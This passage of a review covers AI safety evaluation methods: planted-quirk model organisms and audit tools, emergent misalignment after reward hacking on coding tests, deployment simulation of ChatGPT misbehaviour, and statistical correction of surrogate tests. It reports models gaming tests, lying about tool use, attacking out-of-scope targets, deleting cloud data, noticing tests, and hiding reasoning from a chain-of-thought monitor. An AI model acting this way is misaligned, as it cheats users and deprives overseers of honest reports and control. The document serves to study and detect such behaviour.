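One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often it led to the right quirk.

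| Organisms | Quirk identified (%) |
|---|---|
| All trained organisms | 41.1 |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8 |
| Students of trained organisms | 16.3 |
| Students of organisms trained on demonstrations | 28.9 |
| Students of organisms trained on documents | 21.7 |
| Students of organisms trained by DPO | 5.6 |

Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest score in almost every comparison that used the oracle or activation steering. With the logit lens, however, which translates a model's internal activations directly into words, the integrated organism was not especially hard to read for the Italian food quirk.

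Few other patterns held across quirks, models and tools. Mixing in unrelated data, which Minder and colleagues had proposed as a remedy, made two of eight OLMo organisms harder for the oracle to read and two easier, and hardly affected the other four. Changing only the source of the training data also changed the scores. When the researchers retrained the cake organisms with the data in a different order, the scores hardly moved, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the large differences between methods.

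The students provide a difficult test without requiring access to a company's full training data. But few misaligned models are likely to acquire their behaviour by imitating another misaligned model, so a tool's low score on a student may underestimate how well it would do in practice. The integrated organisms are more relevant to forecasts of deployment, but they cover only harmless quirks, one stage of training, and models with about a billion parameters.

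### When realistic organisms are easier to read

The Lottery results suggest that realism makes hidden behaviour harder to detect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, published in October, found a case where the opposite holds. They argue that researchers should check what else training has changed, besides planting the behaviour. They propose these measures:

- how often the organism shows the behaviour, both when the trigger is present and when it is absent
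- its general knowledge, measured on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam
- the quality of its ordinary conversation
- how easily a judge model can tell its written reasoning from the original model's
- how many of the words translated from its activation differences relate to the planted behaviour

Wang and colleagues applied these measures to 19 of the Lottery's OLMo organisms. Two cake organisms each showed their quirk about 71% of the time, but one responded normally to ordinary requests while the other repeated itself. The logit lens revealed cake-related words more often in the one that responded normally. Across all 19, the logit lens tended to work better on organisms that more closely resembled the original model. Its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, 0.61 with conversation quality and 0.58 with natural reasoning.

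Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 80 organisms from another project, each trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. The originals had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and had become worse at conversation and reasoning. After they were retrained by DPO, the organisms whose knowledge and conversation recovered most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens. This is better evidence than the correlation across the 19 organisms, because it compares two versions of each organism that follow the same rule. The retraining may still have changed other things that affect the logit lens.

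These findings are compatible with the Lottery's. Narrow training can leave an artificial trace that makes a behaviour easier to find, but it can also damage a model so much that its activations no longer translate into sensible words. Which effect is larger may depend on the tool. The Lottery's clearest results came from activation oracles and steering, while Wang and colleagues report theirs for the logit lens. The papers also differ in how they measure realism, which in the Lottery means that the quirk came from a realistic training process and for Wang and colleagues means that the finished model still resembles the original.

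The pattern did not hold consistently in a third set of organisms. Wang and colleagues trained medical models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, or choose low doses for Asian patients. They used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. It revealed more of the racial bias in organisms with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in organisms with better conversational ability (−0.40). A tester therefore can't correct a tool's score by assuming that unrealistic organisms are always too easy or always too hard.

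The study also suggests that diluting training data is not always good advice. Adding ordinary chat data made the medical organisms' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of their reasoning contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The undiluted organisms already had almost no readable traces in their activations, so they didn't need the chat data. A developer should measure the traces first and add unrelated data only if the traces are a problem.

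Wang and colleagues prefer to move the finished organism part of the way back to the original model. If W₀ stands for the original model's internal numbers and W₁ for the organism's, the merged model has:

W = (1 − q) × W₀ + q × W₁

The model is the full organism at q = 1 and the original at q = 0. In one organism biased by patients' age, lowering q to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before while making the model more like the original in other respects. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too rare to count as successfully planted. The best q will differ between organisms, so developers have to measure both the behaviour and the damage at several values.

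### Are existing organisms too damaged to use?

Arcadia Alignment tested several published sets of organisms and concluded that many are "fried", meaning training has damaged them in unrelated ways. Most had less consistent preferences than the original models and were worse at following instructions, even when their general knowledge was nearly intact.

A smaller set of AuditBench organisms was based on Qwen 3 14B and trained on documents. These organisms mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer in 15.2% of 18,584 completions, although the prompts did not tell them to play PRISM-4. When given the words "Imagine a world", one organism continued with a passage about PRISM-4's lack of transparency. In a sample of 300 of these mentions, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden behaviour as an established fact.

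Together, these figures imply that an auditor who read 100 completions would expect to find about three that gave away the secret and had nothing to do with the prompt. A real misaligned model would probably not have been trained on thousands of documents describing its own secret, so a tool that succeeds by collecting such leaks would lose this advantage in deployment.

One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had trained the Qwen organisms in a new chat format and without the step-by-step reasoning those models normally write. This probably explains some of the damage that Arcadia Alignment found, such as an organism that used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time. The developer also pointed out that AuditBench's main results come from the Llama organisms.

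The reply explains the leaked documents less convincingly. Another group of researchers commented that they had found leaks in many published organisms outside AuditBench. They built a tool that ranks an organism's completions by how much more likely the organism is to write them than a trusted model is. They say it found the hidden behaviour in 73% of AuditBench audits on average, and in nearly all audits of organisms trained on documents. AuditBench's own high scores for plain-text continuation also suggest that leaks are not confined to the Qwen models.

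A different critic objected to the word "fried", arguing that ordinary web text is a poor test for a model trained to chat, and that a model trained to speak like a poet will naturally follow some instructions less precisely. The critic saw the behaviours as too conspicuous, which is a problem for testing audits but may not matter for other research. This seems a fair reading of most of the evidence, so whether a model organism is good enough depends on what someone wants to learn from it.

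### Does cheating in training lead to wider misbehaviour?

Researchers who study how misalignment arises change something about the training and see what behaviour follows, rather than training the final behaviour in directly. The best-known recent example concerns reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task. For instance, a coding model might end a program early with a signal that all tests have passed. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations, a pattern called emergent misalignment.

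The result would matter to any company that trains models on flawed coding tasks, but outsiders couldn't inspect Anthropic's models or training system. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore repeated the experiment with open models. They gave two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS programming-contest problems with three known ways to cheat.

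Like Anthropic, they told the models about the cheats in two ways. In the prompted version, the instructions described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. In the document version, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and papers that described the cheats. Reinforcement learning then rewarded solutions that passed the tests, whether honest or not.

All four models learned to cheat in the prompted version. In the document version, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The table gives an overall misalignment score, which combines several tests, and the result of the test that contributed most to it, which checks whether the model will frame a colleague. The prompted rows show some of the most misaligned runs, while the document rows show every run that learned to cheat.

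| Version | Model | Overall score (%) | Framed a colleague (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Olmo 7B | 4.0 | 18 |
| Prompted | Olmo 32B | 6.4 | 27 |
| Prompted | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1 | 4 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, two runs | 12.8 and 10.0 | 65 and 39 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, two runs | 6.3 and 5.7 | 25 and 15 |

The two Olmo 7B runs differed only in their random starting point, yet one framed a colleague far more often than the other. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models on the same problems with the cheats disabled. The larger Olmo was clearly more misaligned than its control. The smaller Olmo's control had itself become slightly misaligned, so less of that model's high score can be attributed to cheating.

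The documents themselves may have increased misalignment. Anthropic had found that training on them did not increase it before reinforcement learning began, but in the reproduction it did for Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. Anyone who compares only the original and final models could therefore blame cheating for a change that the documents caused.

In 2026, other researchers left out both the documents and the hints. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a wide variety of coding tasks, and the models discovered the cheats during training. The cheating sometimes carried over to new kinds of task. But scores on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study stayed close to zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. The researchers also added instructions calling cheating dangerous and unacceptable, hoping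 that disobeying them would make the models misbehave more generally, but it did not.

| | Anthropic | Golechha and colleagues | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B |
| How models learned of cheats | Documents or prompt | Documents or prompt | By trying things in training |
| Tasks | The company's own coding tasks | Contest problems with three cheats | Varied tasks with many cheats |
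| Cheating | Yes | Yes, except GPT-OSS after documents | Yes |
| Wider misbehaviour | Consistent | Inconsistent | Almost none |

Reward hacking therefore recurred in all three studies, but emergent misalignment did not. The documents may contribute to misalignment by teaching a model to connect cheating with being a bad AI, but they can't be necessary, because Anthropic and Golechha's team both saw some misalignment in the prompted version. Kimi and GPT-OSS are also susceptible, because both became broadly misaligned when researchers trained them directly on bad examples instead of using reinforcement learning.

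Another possible explanation is that a model that repeats a few memorized cheats comes to treat cheating as part of its character, while one that needs many different cheats only learns techniques. Golechha and colleagues suspect the cause is the KL penalty, a setting that discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. When they raised it, Olmo 32B more often cheated without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and they think such cheating may lead to less misalignment. The three studies differ in too many ways for us to single out any of these explanations.

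Given Anthropic's result, a company that finds reward hacking in its own training should test for wider misbehaviour, but it can't predict how much it will find from another company's model. To measure the misbehaviour, the company would need a control run with the cheats disabled, several random starting points, and tests after each stage of training.

### Checks before trusting a tool's score

A team that wants to use organisms to evaluate a detection tool can reduce these problems with the following checks:

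1. **Measure the behaviour with and without its trigger.** If the team is comparing organisms, it should match how often they show the behaviour, as in the Lottery. Otherwise a tool may seem to work better on one training method only because that method produced a stronger behaviour.

2. **Compare the organism with the original model.** The comparison should cover knowledge, conversation, instruction-following and written reasoning. A drop that the planted behaviour doesn't explain is a reason to retrain the organism or merge it part of the way back.

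3. **Look for leaked training material.** The team should generate at least a few hundred completions from unrelated prompts, with and without the organism's usual instructions, and search them for names and phrases from the training data. It should also check whether the average activation difference reveals the topic.

4. **Run the same audit on the original model.** An agent with ten guesses can sometimes be right by listing common faults such as flattery. If its guesses match the planted behaviour in 60% of audits of the organism and 20% of audits of the original, the score of 60% includes a good deal of guesswork. This control also reveals tools that produce false confessions.

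5. **Include simple competitors.** The team should compare the tool with ordinary questioning and with reading the model's reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' medical organisms, how often the reasoning openly mentioned the bias had a correlation of 0.79 with success by questioning alone. A sophisticated tool adds little where the model already writes down what it is doing.

6. **Vary the training method and the underlying model.** At a minimum, the organisms should include some trained on demonstrations, some trained by DPO and some students, with integrated training where the original data are available. The team should report each group's score separately, because an average depends on how many easy organisms happen to be in the collection.

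7. **Count organisms, not audits.** Sixteen audits of one organism reveal little about the next one. AuditBench has 14 behaviours for each combination of training methods, so a tool that finds half of them has a standard error of about 13 percentage points as an estimate for new behaviours.

8. **Keep some organisms out of the tool's development.** Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of their 56 organisms to refine their tools. A stricter test would also reserve a whole training method, build those organisms only after the tool is final, and have someone who doesn't know the planted behaviours run the audits.

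## Replaying recent user conversations before release

An AI company about to replace one chatbot with another already has a huge record of what its users ask for. Deployment simulation uses that record to forecast how often the new model will misbehave. The tested model is the one people will use, unlike a model organism.

### How the simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps for forecasting the behaviour of a new model, X, from conversations with the current model, Y:

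1. **Sample conversations.** Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y, and cut each conversation off there.
2. **Generate new replies.** Have X write the next reply in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. **Look for new problems.** Run an automated audit of the replies to find types of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. **Forecast the rates.** Fix a set of grading instructions for each type of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
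5. **Check the forecasts.** After release, run the same graders on real conversations with X.

Because the simulation generates only one reply per conversation, it can't show how users would react to X. In preliminary experiments, though, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

The same graders produce both the forecast and the outcome, so comparing the two can hide the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all lies in both simulated and real replies, the forecast can look perfect even though users receive twice as many lies as it predicted.

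### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues tested the method on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, coding sessions and conversations with attached files. The results apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic.

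The graders looked for 20 types of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, which covers nine types of harmful content and consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other used the previous model's rates as its predictions.

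For the types that the difficult prompts cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so for 7 (54%). Across all 20 types, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of changes this large.

Three of the six misses from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. None of the models gave an unsafe reply to those prompts, so the test could not predict a change. For the 14 rates that changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly for 8 and the difficult prompts for 9, so neither did much better than chance.

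### Forecasting the rates for GPT-5.4

Developers also want to know how common a misbehaviour will be. According to OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts had a median multiplicative error of 1.5×, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Forecast and real rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), partly because the rates ranged so widely.

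GPT-5.4 provides the strictest test because Williams and colleagues committed to their forecasts for it before seeing the outcomes. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two mistakes in the simpler forecasts, both of which had made the simulation look better by comparison. The table gives the p-value for the claim that the simulation was more accurate than each alternative.

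| Stage | Against unchanged rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final comparison provides no evidence that the simulation was better overall than assuming nothing would change. The evidence that it was better than the difficult prompts is stronger, but Williams and colleagues caution that this result is not confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

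The next table shows some of the successes and failures. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
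| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, which would have been a valuable warning. But it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose by a fifth. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

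A few common types of misbehaviour largely determine the overall result because the registered score gives them the most weight. The average favours the assumption of unchanged rates over the simulation. Excluding fabricated facts would reverse that result, while excluding lies about tools would make it much stronger.

The simulated rate was closer to the deployment rate than the previous model's rate was for 8 of the 11 types that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. The comparison on those 11 types favors the simulation, because assuming no change is always wrong by at least 1.5× for them. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change.

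A more practical test uses only the types for which the simulation predicted that the rate would change by a factor of at least 1.5 from GPT-5.2's real rate. The forecast was closer than the old rate for four of these eight types. This suggests that a large predicted change is a good reason to investigate further, but not to assume that the change will happen.

### Separating two sources of error

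A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users' conversations change after the release. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. If F is the original forecast, R is the rate in this replay and D is the real rate, then:

F/D = (F/R) × (R/D)

F and R use the same model and environment but different conversations, so F/R measures the effect of the changed conversations. R and D use the same model and conversations from the same period, so R/D measures the effect of the environment. The two errors can partly cancel if they are in opposite directions.

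The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5×. The environment must therefore account for at least a factor of 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search or a file may give a different result when the simulation runs. These explanations are plausible for calculator hacking, which depends on how the model uses a tool, but testing them properly would require a new forecast with the repaired software.

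Before a release, a company can check its simulation by using the current model to replay that model's own past conversations, then comparing the resulting rates with those seen in deployment. If the simulation can't reproduce the behaviour of a model already in use, it is unlikely to predict the next model's behaviour accurately.

The error from changed conversations was small, but it may not stay small. All four releases were similar products, and a major new feature could change what people ask for. Misbehaviour rates also vary from week to week with the same model, and for a typical misbehaviour this variation was larger than the difference between consecutive releases. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period but now think using only the most recent ones may work better.

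The simulation was better at discovering calculator hacking than at forecasting its rate. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before that release. But calculator hacking was very common in GPT-5.1, and it was the only new type of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the result is limited evidence of how well the audit finds less frequent problems.

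### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It can make a surrogate misleading because a model that behaves well only during tests may have no surrogate gap but a large deployment gap.

A test can also overstate how often a model will misbehave in deployment, if the model misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, describes a possible case. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked targets on the internet that were outside its assignment. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced its actions.

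Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as a test or real use. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was in an alignment test and for metagaming. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, such as whether a hidden grader will check an answer.

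| Sign of awareness (% of conversations) | Real traffic | Deployment simulation | Capability tests | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38 | 5.12 | 98.9–100 | 99.99–100 |
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0 | 1.2–26.8 |
| Metagaming | 0.12 | 0.076 | 0.8–29.1 | 61.9–76.0 |

The simulation was much closer to real traffic than any ordinary test. The classifier mostly relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to create a file called solution.py. Most of its mistakes on real traffic involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

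The aim is therefore to match the awareness found in deployment, not to eliminate it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes awareness caused by the task from awareness caused by the test environment. A task that looks like a test will probably look like one in deployment too, but a fake file system appears only in the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, also uses the rate of awareness in deployment as its reference point for safety tests.

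Slightly lower test awareness in the simulation may even be a sign that the simulation lacks realism. In a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, one commenter noted that tool errors and unexpected file changes can make a model suspect a test, in both real and simulated use. The commenter suggested that this is why awareness was lower when the simulation did not include tools.

The near-perfect match also comes from an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations and the earlier replies were in its own style. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older model began. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), six models judged whether real coding conversations were tests. Which model wrote the conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, and regenerating up to nine of the final messages did not remove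 this effect.

This is a reason to measure awareness in the actual forecast, with the new model and the old conversations, especially for outsiders who replay one company's conversations with another company's model. It does not show that models can recognize a replay, since some models' ordinary conversations look more like tests than others'.

Researchers disagree about how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and another in which awareness in the chain of thought had only a limited effect. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that such awareness causally affected misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3.

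A model can also be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of each of six models. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's test scenarios, later training reduced metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

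### Simulating tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read files, change code or contact other services. Those files and services may have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses. They gave this tool simulator four aids:

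- the original conversation, so that it can repeat the earlier result when the new agent makes the same call
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

The researchers tested the simulator on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw two endings to the same conversation, one real and one simulated, and had to choose the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing.

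This result shows only that one judge could not find the difference, not that the agent misbehaves equally often in both environments. Comparing misbehaviour rates directly is a better check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates were close to the real ones. But an agent replaying its own tasks is easier to simulate, because it is likely to repeat many of its earlier tool calls. The original conversation is less helpful when a new agent takes an unusual approach, which may be just what a developer is worried about.

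OpenAI has continued to use the method. Simulations before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol helped show that it exceeded users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 employee coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

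That is a fall of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 69%, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing two simulated models on the same tasks also removes errors that affect both equally.

Errors that affect the two models differently remain a concern. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in it. Some of the fall could therefore be due to Astra revealing less in its reasoning rather than behaving better.

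Astra's reasoning also showed signs of evaluation awareness more often, in 9.6% of simulated tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI removed every task on which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring, but this check can't account for awareness that the models did not write down.

OpenAI prefers to judge realism by how often a judge model mistakes the simulated run for the real one, because the original traffic came from several models. For Astra, this rate was 42.6%. But the rate doesn't show whether Astra itself suspects a test. The most relevant comparison would be between Astra's suspicion of being tested in the simulation and its suspicion in the same kind of real work.

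### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample a company's private conversations. A possible substitute is WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators collected them by offering users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average multiplicative error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a given misbehaviour less often, they were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but a single comparison would often be wrong.

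Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 types of misbehaviour in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. Forecast and real rates correlated at 0.65, and about 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Forecasts from WildChat can therefore usually separate common problems from very rare ones, but they can't show whether a rate is below a strict limit.

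Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either, which makes it harder to judge whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 3.6× to 4.0×. Williams and colleagues report 2.5× and 3.1× for the same comparison. The figures differ because Sheahan and Carroll included more models. But errors roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, a type of dishonesty that graders can hardly judge from the reply alone.

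WildChat is much less useful for agent-related behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll identified six such types, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, and report that forecast errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the other types. This ratio can't come from the same averages as the 3.6× figure. A multiplicative error is never below 1, so if the average over eight types of misaligned behaviour is 3.6×, the average for the six agent-related ones is at most about 4.5×. The figure of 37 is not a reliable guide to how large an error to expect. Forecasts for these types were also significantly worse on a separate statistical score, which supports the general conclusion.

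The reason is probably that the conversations are old and simple. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. A current model has few opportunities in such conversations to misuse a tool or misreport a long piece of work. Researchers would need a newer public dataset with long tasks and tool use, and a company would have to check it against private traffic.

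### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They had each model reply to 10,000 prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the results with published scores from Petri, the automated audit that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.8. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.973, with 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

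The agreement is surprising because WildChat consists mostly of ordinary requests, while Petri tests for serious failures such as deception and resistance to oversight. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour in high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts and excessive compliance, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about rare, serious ones. They don't know which is right, but separate scores for each type of failure would help. If the second explanation is right, the agreement should weaken when Petri's score includes only serious failures.

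The rankings could also agree for more mundane reasons. If newer models generally do better on both tests, release dates alone could produce much of the correlation. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the grading with o3 and got nearly the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share any bias.

The 0.973 figure measures agreement between two surrogates. Nobody compared either ranking with how often these 11 models misbehave in real use, so both could be wrong in the same way. The best available figure for rank agreement with deployment comes from Sheahan and Carroll's study of five OpenAI models. They ranked the models on each type of misbehaviour, once by WildChat rates and once by real rates, and the average correlation was 0.57. An overall score might do better because it averages out some of the noise in individual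 types, but testing that would require other companies to share their real rates.

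## Correcting a surrogate with a few real trials

Developers can still use a surrogate whose estimates are too high or too low on average. If they run a few dozen real trials, they can measure the surrogate's average error and subtract it. The corrected estimate can be much more precise than one from the real trials alone, but only if the same trials tend to succeed in the surrogate and in reality.

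### Prediction-powered inference

Scientists often have many predictions but few measurements, because measurements are harder to obtain. An astronomer might have computer predictions of the shape of every galaxy in a survey, but human labels for only a few hundred. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to combine the two, building on older techniques from survey sampling. In AI testing, the surrogate result serves as the prediction.

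The team runs N trials on the surrogate only. It also runs n paired trials, in which the same system faces the same conditions on the surrogate and in reality. Let f be a trial's surrogate result and Y its real result. Then:

- corrected estimate = (average of f over the N surrogate trials) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs)
- standard error = √[var(Y − f)/n + var(f)/N]

The second term of the estimate is the rectifier, which removes the surrogate's average error. Surrogate trials are easy to run, so N can be large, and most of the uncertainty comes from the n pairs. With real trials alone, the standard error would be √[var(Y)/n]. The surrogate therefore helps when Y − f varies less than Y does.

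The corrected estimate is right on average no matter how bad the surrogate is, as long as the paired trials and the extra surrogate trials sample the same conditions. If a team runs paired trials only on easy tasks, it measures the surrogate's error only on those tasks.

The team also can't use the same real trials to build the surrogate and to correct it. The surrogate would agree with those trials better than with new ones, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that this makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

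### A worked example

A team runs a robot policy 1,000 times in a simulator, and 72% of the attempts succeed. The team then sets up 50 other scenes both in the simulator and in a real room. In these scenes, the policy succeeds 70% of the time in the simulator and 58% in reality. The simulator overstates the success rate by 12 points, so the corrected estimate of the real success rate is 72 − 12 = 60%.

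The precision of this estimate depends on how often the paired results disagree. Suppose they disagree in 6 scenes, all simulated successes that failed in reality. Then Y − f is −1 in 6 pairs and 0 in the other 44, so its variance is 0.12 − 0.12² = 0.1056. The variance of the 1,000 simulated results is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The standard error is √(0.1056/50 + 0.2016/1,000) = 0.048, or 4.8 points. With the 50 real trials alone, the standard error is 7.0 points, and the team would need about 105 real trials to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

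If 10 pairs disagree instead, 8 in one direction and 2 in the other, the average correction is still 12 points, but the standard error is 6.3. The simulator then helps only as much as about 12 extra real trials would. With 14 disagreements, split 10 to 4, the standard error is 7.4, and the team would do better to ignore the simulator.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the surrogate a weight, λ:

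corrected estimate = (average of Y over the pairs) + λ × (average of f over the N surrogate trials − average of f over the pairs)

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the surrogate. When estimating an average, the best weight is cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × var(f)], which the team can estimate from its data. The table shows the effect on the example.

| Pairs that disagree | Standard error, λ = 1 | Best weight | Standard error, best weight |
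|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (6 and 0) | 4.8 | 0.79 | 4.6 |
| 10 (8 and 2) | 6.3 | 0.61 | 5.7 |
| 14 (10 and 4) | 7.4 | 0.43 | 6.4 |

With the best weight, even the simulator that disagrees 14 times is slightly useful. Running more simulations would hardly help, because the 50 pairs limit the precision. With 6 disagreements and a weight of 1, a million simulated trials would lower the standard error only from 4.8 to 4.6 points.

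These formulas assume a fairly large sample and can fail badly when disagreements are rare. If all 50 pairs agree, the estimated variance of Y − f is zero and the correction looks almost perfectly precise. But a surrogate that is wrong in 5% of trials would produce 50 agreeing pairs about 8% of the time. For a behavior as rare as dangerous medical advice in 1 of 10,000 replies, a team would need a paired sample large enough to contain some real cases.

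### SureSim

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* presents SureSim, a method that applies prediction-powered inference to robot arms. Its confidence intervals are valid for small samples, which avoids the problem with the simple formula. SureSim also includes the simulated half of each pair in the simulator's average, which makes little difference when N is much larger than n.

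The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. The robot had to pick up an object and put it on a plate or in a box, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. Each test used 60 paired trials. The extra simulations used up to about 2,100 objects from a public library of 3D models. The researchers tested two policies, one trained only to pick up a tomato and the other a version of π0 fine-tuned on seven objects.

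| Test | Correlation between paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
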